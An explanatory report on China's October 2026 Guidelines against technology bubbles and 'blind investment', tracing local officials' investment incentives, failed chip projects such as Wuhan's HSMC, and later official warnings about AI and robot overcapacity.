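# China's October 2026 measures against technology investment bubbles and reckless official investment

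## How Chinese officials invest in favoured industries

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces (the Guidelines). "New quality productive forces" is Xi Jinping's 2023 term for growth that comes from innovation and high technology. According to China Daily's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), the Guidelines contain 19 key measures in five areas, from scientific research to talent development. Most of the text promotes technology, but in a few sentences at the end the leadership warns against bubbles and "blind investment", meaning investment made without checking demand, technology or local conditions. It also bans the misuse of policies in the slogan's name and promises to hold people responsible for major losses.

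Officials outside Beijing write most of China's industrial policy. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used large language models to search about 3 million public documents from 2000 to 2022 and found some 768,000 that set out to shape particular industries. The central government issued 13% of these, provinces 45% and cities 39%, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a brief on the study from Stanford's SCCEI.

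### Who issues what

Below the central government, mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, about 330 cities, and then counties and townships. At each level a Party secretary outranks the governor or mayor, and in practice the Party organisation one level up chooses both.

The leadership sets national priorities in five-year plans, the 15th of which covers 2026 to 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, drafts much of these plans, and provinces and cities write their own to match. The NDRC also helps select individual projects. Liu explains in *China's Economic Grand Strategy* that, for a 2022 programme of cheap loans for new equipment, the NDRC worked with local governments, central agencies and state companies to list approved projects, and banks then decided which to fund. Since March 2023, two Party commissions, one for science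 and technology and one for finance, have ranked above the ministries in those fields.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council issues regulations, and ministries and local governments issue rules. Horsley notes in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that the Legislation Law covers only these three classes. It excludes many other official documents, probably millions, that are still generally binding.

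An "opinion" (意见) is outside the three classes. The Party and the state have shared one set of rules on official documents since July 2012. The copy kept by the CECC, a US congressional commission, *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, lists 15 types of document. Officials use an order to promulgate regulations, and an opinion to give views on an important question and ways of handling it. By contrast with an opinion, a September 2026 regulation on local market regulators came with a decree signed by Premier Li Qiang, and its 19 articles had a fixed starting date of 1 November, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations to improve management of local market regulators* (2026).

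That does not mean officials can ignore an opinion. Under the same paperwork rules, a ministry may not give orders to a provincial Party committee or government on its own authority. It can write to them on specific matters with the State Council's consent, which it must record in the text. The Central Committee and the State Council face no such limit, and a joint document from them reaches the Party secretary and the governor of every province at once. The Green Finance & Development Center's *Interpretation of the Opinions of the General Office* similarly predicted that a joint opinion on energy saving from April 2026 would steer Party and government bodies for years, although it was not a regulation. That opinion came only from the two bodies' general offices, a step lower in rank than the Guidelines.

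An official who disregards the Guidelines does not break a statute merely by doing so, but does defy the organisation that decides his or her next post. Ministries and provinces write binding rules later, sometimes years later. The Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on a "unified national market", free of local barriers, in April 2022. According to Cui's *China steps up legislation to improve business environment* (2026), a regulation on the subject was still being planned in September 2026.

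### What a city can offer a company

Officials call persuading companies to set up in their area "investment attraction". Local governments control the supply of urban land, so they can sell a factory site below its market price. They can pay cash subsidies, which appear in 48% of the city-level policies that Fang and colleagues classified, compared with 25% of the central ones. They can also refund part of a company's tax. A government investment fund, which holds state money and is meant to attract other investors, can buy a stake in the company. Local governments also own companies, called local government financing vehicles, that borrow for projects outside the official budget and can put up the buildings and roads.

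Fang and colleagues found that richer cities adopted industrial funds earlier and relied more on tax deductions, while poorer ones relied on cheap land, which takes less cash to provide.

Beijing has been restricting some of the methods that local governments use to attract investment. After a 2024 ban on local tax breaks, a Liaoning University researcher advised regions to first remove the breaks that companies could most easily do without, to avoid greater harm to the local economy, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Regions Seek New Corporate Investment Drivers After Tax Break Ban*. The national tax authority stepped up its campaign against illicit local tax incentives in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China intensifies crackdown on illicit local tax incentives* (2026). The government has also promised, in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Action Plan for Stabilizing and Optimizing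 Utilization of Foreign Investment*, to work faster on lists of what local governments may and may not do to attract investment.

An invented project shows how the tools fit together. A company wants to build a battery factory for 5 billion yuan, and a mid-sized city wants to have it. The city sells the company a site worth 350 million yuan for 150 million. It promises a grant of 200 million when production starts. The money for the factory itself comes from four places:

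| Who pays | Million yuan | In return for |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 1,200 | 60% of the shares |
| The city's investment fund | 800 | 40% of the shares |
| The city's financing vehicle, with borrowed money | 800 | A factory hall, rent-free to the company for five years |
| State-owned banks | 2,200 | Loans secured on the machines |

When the land and the grant are counted, the company has risked 1.15 billion yuan of its own money. The city has put in 2 billion yuan in the form of the shares, the hall, the land discount and the grant.

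The central bank may make the bank loans even cheaper. Under a facility from April 2024, Liu writes, a bank could refinance 60% of a qualifying technology or equipment loan at 1.75%, when the benchmark rate was 2.5%. That lowered the bank's cost of funding the loan to 2.05%. Ministries drew up the lists of eligible firms and projects, but banks could still refuse a borrower, and they bore all the default risk.

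If the factory fails, the city can report the project's benefits years before anyone has to record the losses. In the first year the city signs the contract, breaks ground and reports a 5 billion yuan project to the province. Production begins in the third year, and the city can report output and jobs. The fund may keep valuing its shares at their purchase price. The hall was not due to earn rent before the eighth year, so the lack of rent worries nobody, and the financing vehicle can roll over its loan when it falls due. By the time someone has to write down the shares and find a new tenant for a hall wired for a battery maker, the Party secretary who signed the contract has probably left.

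### Why officials take the risk

Superiors judge a city's leaders partly on investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue, as SCCEI notes, and compare them with the leaders of other cities in the same province. A mayor can therefore fall behind because a neighbouring city attracts a battery factory. Trivium China's *Beijing takes aim at local government subsidy wars* (2026) describes competition in many key industries as a contest among local governments as well as among firms.

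Tax gives local governments a second reason to invest in these industries, even if their officials don't care about promotion. Local governments keep half of the value-added tax and 40% of the income tax that most companies pay, and much of this money goes to the place where goods are produced, wherever the customers live. A city that buys cheap batteries from a neighbouring province therefore earns very little tax revenue from them.

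A city leader's formal term is five years, and many leave sooner. VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, a summary of research by three economists, follows local policies for the five years before and after the departure of the city Party secretary who started them. Adoption of the policy fell after the secretary left. Fang and colleagues found that the industries a city favours are generally related to those it favoured the year before, with a coefficient of 0.37. Where the new leader had run another city the year before, that coefficient was 0.28, and the city's choices were also related to those of the leader's previous city, with a coefficient of 0.09. The effect is small, but it means that a leader can take a plan to a new city while the previous city is left with the debts from it.

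New leaders also tend to follow their superiors more closely in the year they arrive, perhaps to show loyalty, as Fang and colleagues suggest. This makes a national slogan attractive for reasons that have little to do with the local economy. Zuo's *China's localities need 'profound reform' to draw investment, state newspaper says* describes a front-page commentary in which the state-owned Economic Daily complained that land deals, tax breaks and subsidies had led to look-alike competition and protectionism.

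### Overcapacity, bubbles and ten invented cities

Overcapacity means that firms can produce more than they can sell at a price that covers their costs. In a bubble, buyers pay more for shares, start-ups or land than future earnings can justify, because they expect to resell at a higher price. Either can occur without the other. Steelmakers can have idle furnaces while their shares trade cheaply, and investors can bid up the price of a company that has not yet built anything. But a bubble can add to overcapacity when high share prices let companies raise money cheaply for new plants.

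Another invented case illustrates how reasonable decisions can lead to overcapacity. Ten cities each build a plant that can make 100 units a year, but the whole country wants only 400. Total capacity is 1,000 units, so the average utilisation rate, the share of capacity in use, is 40%. Each plant needs 70% to break even. The market has room for five plants, which would run at 80%. With a sixth, the average would fall to 67% and the typical plant would lose money.

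The 40% is only an average, and five plants running at 80% with five standing empty would give the same figure. Each mayor can hope to have one of the five running plants. Suppose a city spends 2 billion yuan on its plant, as in the battery project, and gets nothing back if the plant fails, but gains 5 billion over the years in taxes, wages and returns on its shares if it survives. With ten equal contestants for five places, each city has a one-half chance of success and an expected return of 2.5 billion, more than the 2 billion it spends. An eleventh and a twelfth city would also do well to enter, since five-twelfths of 5 billion is still 2.08 billion, but a thirteenth would expect to lose money. The twelve cities would together spend 24 billion yuan to win 25 billion, which five cities could have won for 10 billion.

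This assumes that every city pays its own losses. If state banks or the central government cover half of each stake, each city risks only 1 billion, and 24 cities can enter before the expected gain disappears. A leader who will have left office before the plant closes has even less reason to stay out once twelve cities have entered. Chinese officials call it a "rush" (一哄而上) when many places enter the same industry at once.

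The 70% threshold also depends on prices holding, and they usually don't. Managers of half-empty plants will accept any order that covers materials and wages, which lowers prices and raises the threshold for all plants, including those that deserve to survive. Officials call these price wars and the duplicated construction behind them "involution-style competition". In early 2026 the Asia Society Center for China Analysis judged the problem systemic, tracing it to bureaucratic incentives and state-bank lending as well as rivalry between firms, and doubted that Beijing could reverse it without broader reform.

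### What economists have measured

The International Monetary Fund paper *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimated that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors across the economy came to about 4% of GDP a year, based on listed companies' accounts and the land registry. It also used a model of how firms use labour and capital to estimate how far these policies had misallocated resources. Subsidies tended to cause excess production, while trade and regulatory barriers held production down. Overall, the paper estimated that misallocation lowered China's total factor productivity, the output the country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%.

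The two figures should not be added. The 4% is support that the state gives to companies, and some of that support pays for useful things. The 1.2% is the efficiency lost to misallocation alone, so the net loss would be smaller if the subsidies also helped firms learn.

Fang and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of the ten cities. For each industry, they ranked cities by when they began to support it and tested whether the same policy did less for latecomers. In cities that adopted a policy, more new firms registered and more capital came in. For latecomers, the gain in new capital was clearly smaller, and so was the average size of the new firms. The number of new firms also rose less, but that difference was not statistically significant. Firms in the pioneering cities had higher revenue and profit, but for latecomers this benefit was smaller and could even be negative.

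The economists offer two explanations. Too many firms may have entered by the time the followers arrived, or the followers may have chosen badly. The economists have evidence of bad choices. Pioneers tended to pick industries in which they already had an advantage, while followers often did not. Followers also favoured simple tools, such as subsidies and land, over research support. Cities did not enter in random order, and late cities may differ from early ones in ways that change over time, so the comparison does not prove that copying caused all the damage. It does fit the invented example, except that the latecomers' odds are worse than equal.

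They found that supportive policies raised productivity for a short time. Research support helped the most, while tools that encouraged new firms to enter, such as promoting entrepreneurship, were associated with lower productivity.

The case for duplication is easiest to examine in shipbuilding. In the 2000s China set out to build the world's largest shipbuilding industry. Much of the support was hidden, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, describe a way to infer subsidies from a model of the whole industry. *China's Industrial Policy*, which studies Chinese yards, uses data on shipyards worldwide and models how firms enter, invest, produce and leave. The policy dramatically raised investment, the number of yards and China's share of the world market. It also created large distortions, split the industry among more firms and left more capacity idle. Chinese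 makers of solar panels and batteries have since reached the top of their world markets through similar crowding.

Crowding can be defended as a way to find the best firms. Nobody in Beijing knows in advance which battery companies are any good, so the government could let them all build and keep the winners. In the example of the invented cities, ten plants cost 10 billion yuan more than five, and five survive, so the search pays only if each survivor is worth at least 2 billion more than a plant that planners would have picked. That is possible where the technology is new and firms differ widely, but much less likely where everyone buys the same machines from the same supplier. The losing plants must also close. If their cities keep them open, the country pays for the search without getting the result. Higher returns also attract more entrants. If each survivor were worth 7 billion yuan,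 17 cities would find it worth building a plant, and together they would spend nearly all of the gain.

Not every Chinese success comes from rivalry between cities. The East is Read's *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't* excerpts work by Wei Chen and Shiping Tang that credits high-speed rail to a single powerful agency, the Ministry of Railways. The ministry centralised purchasing, bargained with foreign suppliers and set the technical standards. In the car industry, by contrast, ministries, industry associations and local governments shared responsibility, and no agency was strong enough to coordinate the transfer of technology.

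Beijing has to some extent taken charge of which industries cities favour. Fang and colleagues found little link between the industries favoured by cities and those favoured by the centre before 2013, but a clear link afterwards. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) studied how policies spread between the centre and the localities, and found that industrial policies from above fitted local conditions poorly and did less for industrial growth. Competition among local officials also distorted the spread of policies, but after weighing the two distortions they concluded that centralising had done significantly more economic harm than good. A campaign against copying that makes cities more obedient to Beijing could therefore reduce the bad investment caused by local competition but increase the bad investment caused by central policies that don't suit local conditions.

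## Failed chip projects and the first promise to punish officials, 2014 to 2022

China's chip drive combined central direction with local rivalry from the start. In June 2014 the State Council published a national plan for integrated circuits (chips), in which it treated dependence on imports as a risk to the country's competitiveness and information security. Ito (2022), a University of Tokyo working paper, lists the main measures: a leading group to tighten the government's direction of the industry, a national investment fund, help for local governments that set up similar funds, more finance for chip companies, and tax breaks.

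The targets that followed left little time for caution. In an October 2015 roadmap, planners set a target for Chinese-made chips to meet 49% of domestic demand by 2020, up from 41% in 2015. A new version in February 2018 raised the 2020 target to 58%, although it put the actual share for 2016 at only 33%. The required gain had grown from 8 percentage points in five years to 25 in four.

The national fund, usually called the Big Fund, started in 2014 with registered capital of 98.7 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *China's investigation into semiconductor Big Fund continues* (2022). The South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* reports that the fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round and 204.1 billion in its second, and that local governments provided more than 300 billion for their own chip industries. The local funding nearly equalled the national fund's two rounds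 combined.

In the first half of 2020, 15 provinces and more than 29 cities secured chip projects, up 84% from the year before, according to the research firm CB Insights. Jo reported in *Over 50 Major Semiconductor Projects Underway as of Last Month* that more than 50 large projects were under way that autumn. Some of the companies new to the industry had previously made cement or clothing.

### Hongxin in Wuhan

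Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, already had a successful chip project in its Donghu zone, where Yangtze Memory was developing advanced flash memory, the chips that store data in phones. Officials in another district, Dongxihu, wanted a chip plant too. The business outlet 36Kr investigated what followed in a January 2021 article. The article has since been deleted, but Boyd translated it in *Billion Dollar Heist*.

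The man who brought Dongxihu its project called himself Cao Shan. His real name was Bao Enbao, and he had only a primary school education. His business cards described him as a vice-president of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's biggest contract chipmaker, and of a New York office of Acer that did not exist. He had already tried Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing without success. Neither he nor his two partners had worked in semiconductors. Long Wei let people believe that he had powerful relatives, and Li Xueyan had sold spirits and traditional medicine and run a restaurant.

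On 12 November 2017 Cao registered a company in Beijing. Four days later it founded Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) with the district government. The Beijing company took 90% of the shares for a promised 1.8 billion yuan, and the district took 10% for 200 million. The district paid, but the South China Morning Post found in corporate records that the Beijing company had still not done so in March 2021. Even if both had paid in full, their capital would have covered 1.6% of the planned 128 billion yuan investment.

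For that sum HSMC was to process 30,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips, each month. It would start with 14-nanometre chips and go on to 7-nanometre ones (smaller numbers mean newer processes). At the time only TSMC and Samsung could make 7-nanometre chips in such volumes. Local authorities expected 50,000 jobs and 60 billion yuan of output a year. When an employee asked why the company did not start with something easier, Cao pointed to the size of the budget, answering that a 65-nanometre project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14-nanometre one 120 billion, according to the article that Boyd translated.

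Hubei put HSMC on its list of key provincial projects in 2018. The general contractor, Torch, had never built a chip plant, and the design was a copy of an old TSMC factory. Engineers who arrived later found the floor was not level and the ceiling was too low for the most important machine. Torch had guaranteed a loan on which HSMC promised to pay the interest, and in May 2019 it transferred 435 million yuan to HSMC, its own client. HSMC then fell behind on the interest, and Torch paid about 11 million yuan of it. A consulting firm run by Li's younger brother paid engineers from other chipmakers to write up their employers' technology, and sold the results to HSMC.

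The project gained credibility in the summer of 2019, when Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, became chief executive. Good engineers followed him. The Dutch company ASML also agreed to sell HSMC a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers, because of his reputation. HSMC welcomed the machine with a ceremony on 22 December 2019.

By then HSMC was running out of money. A subcontractor had sued it and Torch over 41 million yuan in unpaid bills, according to CCAS's *China's Chip Manufacturing Companies Are in Difficulties*, a digest by an Indian think tank. In November a court suspended HSMC's right to use the land for its second phase. TechNode's *HSMC promised China's first 7 nm chips. It didn't go well* (2020) reported that construction had been at a standstill since December. On 20 January 2020 the company pledged the lithography machine, still unused,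 to a Wuhan bank for a 580 million yuan loan. Two days later, just before the Lunar New Year holiday, unpaid construction workers stormed the district government's offices.

Chiang resigned in June and called his time there a nightmare. In July the district government admitted in a report that HSMC was short of capital and might stall. *$18.5 Billion Wuhan Chip Plant in Danger of Stalling* (Yang, 2020) reported the warning to foreign readers in August. Leng's *China's semiconductor dream takes a hit* reports that the district government took the company over late that year, though the South China Morning Post later reported that the city did. Some employees stopped looking for other jobs because they expected new investors. In February 2021 the new managers told the remaining staff, about 240 people, to resign with one month's pay. *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That's Left* (Caixin,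 2021) described three buildings at various stages of construction, and equipment suppliers and builders who were still unpaid. HSMC had made no chips, and Cao and the other senior executives behind it had disappeared.

It is unclear how much money was lost. Peng, in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?*, wrote that 128 billion yuan had vanished, but that was the planned investment, most of which HSMC never received. Wuhan's list of major projects put investment in HSMC at 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to CCAS. 36Kr reported that the district government had invested 6.5 billion by January 2019, yet corporate records show only 200 million of district capital. The district may have lent or guaranteed the rest, or the official totals may include work and equipment that HSMC had ordered but not paid for. If HSMC had received 15.3 billion yuan in cash, it probably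 would not have pawned its best machine for 580 million, unless most of the cash had already gone. None of these accounts gives a final figure for the public loss.

The district could have found several problems before it invested. A call to TSMC or Acer would have shown that the business cards were fake. Cao proposed a single plant that would make everything from 90 to 7 nanometres, and any chip engineer could have told officials that no such plant exists. The company register showed that the majority owner had paid in no capital. This is close to a textbook case of blind investment, and would have been even if the founders had been honest.

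Some people who worked there saw it differently. One engineer told the South China Morning Post that the team was really good and lacked only money, and ASML's inspectors reportedly called it the best they had seen in mainland China. Both opinions could be true even if there was fraud at the top, and they help explain why outsiders kept believing in the company through 2019.

### Jinan, Nanjing, Chengdu and Unigroup

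According to unwire.hk (2021), Cao left Wuhan at the end of 2018 and took several former TSMC engineers to Jinan, in Shandong province, to start a company called Quanxin. According to 36Kr, however, he was still recruiting for HSMC in 2019. Quanxin had a planned investment of 59.8 billion yuan. It stopped paying wages in April 2021, and construction gradually came to a halt. Cao's two projects had a combined planned investment of 187.8 billion yuan, more than the Big Fund had raised in its first round.

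In Nanjing, a government-backed project worth US$3 billion went bankrupt in July 2020 after failing to attract investors. Its owner, Tacoma Nanjing Semiconductor Technology, also known as Dekema, left salaries and taxes unpaid.

The Chengdu city government had chosen a far more plausible partner, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which already had real technology and factories. Their joint plant still failed, closing in 2020 after standing idle for almost two years. The South China Morning Post values it at US$100 million and the 36Kr article at US$10 billion, possibly because one figure refers to money spent and the other to the plan.

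Tsinghua Unigroup was a larger failure. This conglomerate, majority-owned by Tsinghua University, bought chip companies in China and abroad, largely with borrowed money. Its assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). In late 2020 it defaulted on US$198 million of debt and put two memory-chip plants on hold. The Chengdu plant was to cost US$30 billion, and Unigroup had not yet ordered any equipment for it, according to a Nikkei report cited in *Two more China chip projects go belly up* (2020). The Chongqing plant also lacked engineers and a reliable source of technology. Unigroup entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021 and emerged under new owners in 2022.

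### What the planners promised in October 2020

By autumn 2020, the press had reported that more than ten prominent government-sponsored chip projects had collapsed in two years. On 20 October, a reporter asked the NDRC how China could develop the industry without a herd mentality and phony projects. Its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, replied that companies with "no experience, no technology, and no talent" had entered the industry, and that some regions were setting up projects blindly. Her full answer is in *Transcript of the National Development and Reform Commission October Press Conference*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

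Meng announced four steps. The NDRC would strengthen planning to concentrate major projects in fewer companies and regions. It would speed up the detailed measures for a support policy issued earlier that year. It would work with banks and investment funds to detect risky projects early. It would also guide regions to take the risks of major projects more seriously, and would "report and hold accountable those who cause major losses or trigger major risks", on the principle that whoever supports a project is responsible for it (谁支持、谁负责).

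Meng did not say who counted as a supporter, and the newspapers disagreed. Caixin's *A Lot of Chipmakers Have No Idea What They're Doing* (2020) took her to mean the heads of the projects. Global Times' *China's top planner calls for unfinished chip projects to be accountable* (2020) presented her remarks as a warning to local governments. A Beijing News commentary, published in English as China Daily's *Chip projects should bear greater accountability* (2020), expected the authorities to publish details of failed projects as well. The Global Times reading fits best, because Meng made the promise in the same sentence as her remarks about guiding the regions. But her fourth step also covered the responsibilities of companies and financial institutions, so a bank or a company founder could fall under it.

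The corresponding sentence in the 2026 Guidelines is shorter. *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声* (祝, 2026) quotes the Chinese, which translates roughly as "seriously pursue responsibility for major losses caused by rushes, blind investment and the like". Both promises apply only to major losses, and neither sets an amount. The new one has much greater authority because it comes from the Central Committee and the State Council and applies to every industry the slogan covers, while Meng spoke at a press conference for one ministry about one industry.

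The older promise went further in two respects, though. Meng included people who "trigger major risks", so in principle the authorities could have acted before any money was lost. The 2026 sentence applies only after a major loss, which, as in the invented battery project, may not appear in anyone's accounts until the responsible official has left. The drafters also dropped the principle that the supporter is responsible, which was vague but at least pointed to the person who had approved the project, and they put nothing in its place. On 20 October 2026, six years to the day after Meng's answer, the NDRC official Ren Zhongbao quoted the new sentence at a press conference and explained it as a duty to examine projects thoroughly beforehand. He did not specify who would answer for a failure or how in the remarks reported by 郭 (2026) in *国家发展改革委：发展新质生产力坚决避免"一哄而上*.

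### Who was punished

No known public notice names a local official punished for backing HSMC, and the accounts of the Jinan, Nanjing and Chengdu projects don't mention any punished officials either. Superiors may have disciplined or sidelined someone without announcing it. The 36Kr reporters observed that local governments often prefer to absorb such losses quietly, and that it can be hard to tell whether investors, officials or the technology were to blame when a chip project fails. But a promise to "report" offenders does little to deter other officials if they never hear of a case.

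Outside the chip industry, the central government has publicly named bad projects, and courts have convicted a local leader for reckless investment. In October 2021 the government's General Office listed eight construction projects in four heavily indebted provinces and regions that had broken the rules, according to the State Council's *State Council cites construction projects found in violation* (2021). Cao Jiongfang, a former Party secretary of Xiangtan in Hunan (and no relation of the HSMC founder, whose surname was an alias), received a combined 13 years in prison for bribery and abuse of power, as 界面新闻's *市委书记滥用职权违规新增举债435亿，致33个工程烂尾* (2026) reports. He had borrowed for large projects despite debt warnings, legal prohibitions and the objections of colleagues, and left 33 of them unfinished. Prosecutors could show that Cao had broken the rules on borrowing, whereas an official who backs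 a bad chip company with properly approved money may have broken no rule. Even in Cao's case, the court gave a shorter term for abuse of power (four and a half years) than for bribery (eleven and a half).

In the chip industry itself, the arrests came in 2022 and involved the national Big Fund. CCAS's *Ding Wenwu, Head of National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund Under Investigation* cites a Caixin report from that July that investigators had taken away Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Unigroup, and Diao Shijing, who had headed one of its subsidiaries. On 30 July the Party's disciplinary commission announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, who had run the fund, for "serious violations of discipline and laws", a phrase that usually means corruption, according to South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*. No verdict on Ding is publicly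 known.

In May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve, which usually becomes life imprisonment, according to Clarke, in *Former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup sentenced to death for corruption*. He had embezzled more than 470 million yuan of state assets between 2018 and 2021, partly by steering profitable business to companies connected with an associate. This was about 0.16% of Unigroup's 2019 assets. The company failed because of its debt, but the court did not sentence Zhao for borrowing too much.

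So the 2022 cases did not fulfil the promise of 2020. That promise was to punish officials for losses, whether or not anyone had stolen, and it was aimed largely at local governments. The 2022 investigators pursued people suspected of enriching themselves, most of them at the top of the national fund and the companies around it. An official in Dongxihu could learn from Zhao's sentence that embezzlement was punished, but not what would happen to him if he approved a plant without checking who was behind it.

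The distinction between fraud and business failure matters because a rule against causing losses also affects honest officials. If the 36Kr account is right, HSMC was a fraud, and the district was careless but also one of the victims. There had been an earlier fraud in the industry two decades ago, when a Shanghai professor presented the Hanxin, a supposedly Chinese processor that turned out to be a Motorola chip with a new logo (The Young Reporter, 2021). The authorities barred him from state-funded projects. The Chengdu plant looks more like an ordinary business failure, and punishing the officials behind it would mainly teach others to avoid difficult technology. A fair rule would have to take into account what officials checked before they paid, and neither the 2020 promise nor the 2026 wording includes such a test.

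### The companies that succeeded

The same drive also built up companies that now matter worldwide. Yangtze Memory, the neighbour that Dongxihu had envied, ranked third in the world in its type of flash memory in the first quarter of 2026, by both sales and shipments, according to 陈 (2026), in *湖北科投方收购武汉新芯股权后续*. Its parent company is seeking 33 billion yuan in a share listing, the largest sum any company has sought on Shanghai's technology board. Two other chipmakers held the previous records, the memory producer CXMT with 29.5 billion and the contract manufacturer SMIC with 20 billion. SMIC came out of an earlier state programme at the turn of the century, so its success is only partly due to the 2014 plan.

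As some of its early investments matured, the Big Fund began reducing its stakes in several listed chipmakers in early 2026, according to Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026). *国家产业投资基金与企业价值*, by 罗, 宋 and 谢, compared companies before and after the fund invested in them with companies it had not backed. It found that the fund's investment significantly raised a company's value by making finance easier to get and improving market confidence. This is limited evidence in the fund's favour, since investors may value a company more highly simply because they expect the state to support it, whether or not its chips improve. The result also cannot be extended to the local projects, because HSMC's factory was so far from complete that the company could not apply for central government funding.

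Having many companies compete can help find successes like these, but only if the companies test something. HSMC never got as far as a trial product, so its failure did not show whether a newcomer in Wuhan could make 14-nanometre chips. An investor at Decent Capital still expected others to benefit from the collapse, comparing HSMC to a dead whale whose talent and equipment would feed the rest of the ocean. Most of its former engineers did find new jobs quickly.

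Dongxihu is still trying to build a chip industry. In August 2026, builders completed the first part of a new semiconductor park there, with a planned investment of 1.879 billion yuan (李, 潘 and 李, 2026, *武汉临空港泛半导体产业园（一期）（一标段）项目顺利竣工*). That is about 1.5% of what HSMC was supposed to cost, and the district is building standard factory halls that it can rent to more than one company.

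## The new slogan, copied local plans and repeated warnings, 2023 to September 2026

Xi introduced the slogan "new quality productive forces" while touring the provinces in the second half of 2023. The earliest passage in his *因地制宜发展新质生产力*, a collection of excerpts from his speeches, dates from 8 September 2023, when he was visiting Heilongjiang, a farming and heavy-industry province in the north-east. To speed up the formation of these forces, he called for pooling scientific resources to build up emerging industries and "future industries", whose technology is mostly not yet ready for the market. He also wanted officials to upgrade existing manufacturing.

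On 31 January 2024 he explained the term at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders. He defined the new forces as advanced productive forces that are led by innovation and break from the old path of growth. He said they come from technological breakthroughs, new ways of combining labour, capital and other inputs, and industrial upgrading. Their "core marker" is a large rise in total factor productivity.

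By that definition, the new forces include a cement works that halves its fuel bill but not a robot factory without customers. But economists can only estimate total factor productivity afterwards, and they often disagree about the result. A mayor therefore can't show the province a rise in it at the end of the year, but can easily show a list of new industries.

Xi warned against this on 5 March 2024, less than six months after the Heilongjiang visit. He told Jiangsu province's delegation to the National People's Congress that developing the new forces did not mean neglecting or abandoning traditional industries. Officials had to prevent rushes and bubbles, he said, and should not all follow one model. They should build the new before discarding the old, and choose new industries selectively, according to local resources, the existing industrial base and research conditions. His published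 remarks include no threat to punish anyone. The 2026 Guidelines use the same word for a rush, and according to 祝, two of their four principles are "suit local conditions" and "build the new before discarding the old".

The three conditions Xi listed all concern what a place can produce. He did not list demand, or how many other places were about to build the same thing. In the earlier example of the ten invented cities, all ten could have good engineers and a suitable industrial base, and could build their plants while following his advice.

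On 23 May 2024 Xi told a meeting of business leaders and experts that the new forces included upgraded old industries as well as emerging ones. He said officials should not look only at the "new three" (electric cars, lithium batteries and solar panels), or rush in together and then scatter together. Only these two of the collection's 15 excerpts warn against rushes. The six later ones are mostly about research, talent and new industries, and in the last, from April 2025, Xi calls for giving the new forces more prominence in the next five-year plan. The editors may have left out other warnings, but an official who studies the collection will find far more encouragement than caution.

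### Warnings and new support in 2025

On 24 June 2025 Xiangli Bin, a deputy head of the NDRC, reported to the legislature's Standing Committee on behalf of the State Council. In his speech, translated in NPC Observer's *State Council's June 2025 Report* (2025), he began by saying that China had made more than 13 million new energy vehicles in 2024, supplied 80% of the world's solar modules and installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

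He then admitted many problems. Basic research was still weak, and China depended on others for core technology in chips and machine tools. "Phased and structural supply-demand imbalances" in some industries had led to involution-style competition. Innovative companies did not get enough finance, workers' skills did not match what industry needed, and energy consumption was still growing rapidly.

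Only one sentence in that list is about overcapacity. Xiangli did not say which industries he meant, and "phased" suggests the problem is temporary. He also did not mention the local governments that had paid for many of the factories. His complaint about finance implied that technology companies should get more money, although loans to high-tech firms had grown by 13.8% in 2024 to 15.2 trillion yuan.

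Xi was blunter in July, when he asked a Party conference on cities whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, according to the People's Daily. He was objecting to provinces copying one another, and did not call any of the three a bubble. Still, he had used AI as an example of the problem more than a year before the Guidelines appeared.

The NDRC applied its warning to AI in August 2025. That week the State Council had published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy, with targets of over 70% adoption for AI-powered devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reports that at a press conference on the plan, the NDRC official Zhang Kailin told regions to build on their own strengths while "firmly avoiding disorderly competition and blind expansion". The NDRC also promised to keep issuing vouchers that help companies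 pay for computing power, and to try out consumer subsidies for AI products. The vouchers and targets gave local officials a reason to act, and they could ignore the warning without any immediate consequence.

Three months later, on 27 November, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. More than 150 Chinese companies were making them, according to Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), and many of the robots were very similar. Li wanted to prevent such robots from flooding the market and squeezing out real research. She promised faster work on rules for entering and leaving the industry and more technology sharing between companies, but also state support for research and for places to train and test robots.

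Crowding can help to find the best firms, so the number of companies alone does not show that there were too many. But this works only if they try different designs, and Li complained that they were building much the same robot. Investors were not discouraged, and shares in UBTech, an industry leader that might gain if smaller rivals closed, rose by more than 4% the next day. By August 2026 China was producing eight of every ten humanoid and four-legged robots sold worldwide, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年各地培育壮大新兴产业观察* (2026). That is a success in world markets, but the figure does not show how many of the makers earn a profit or how many buyers are state bodies.

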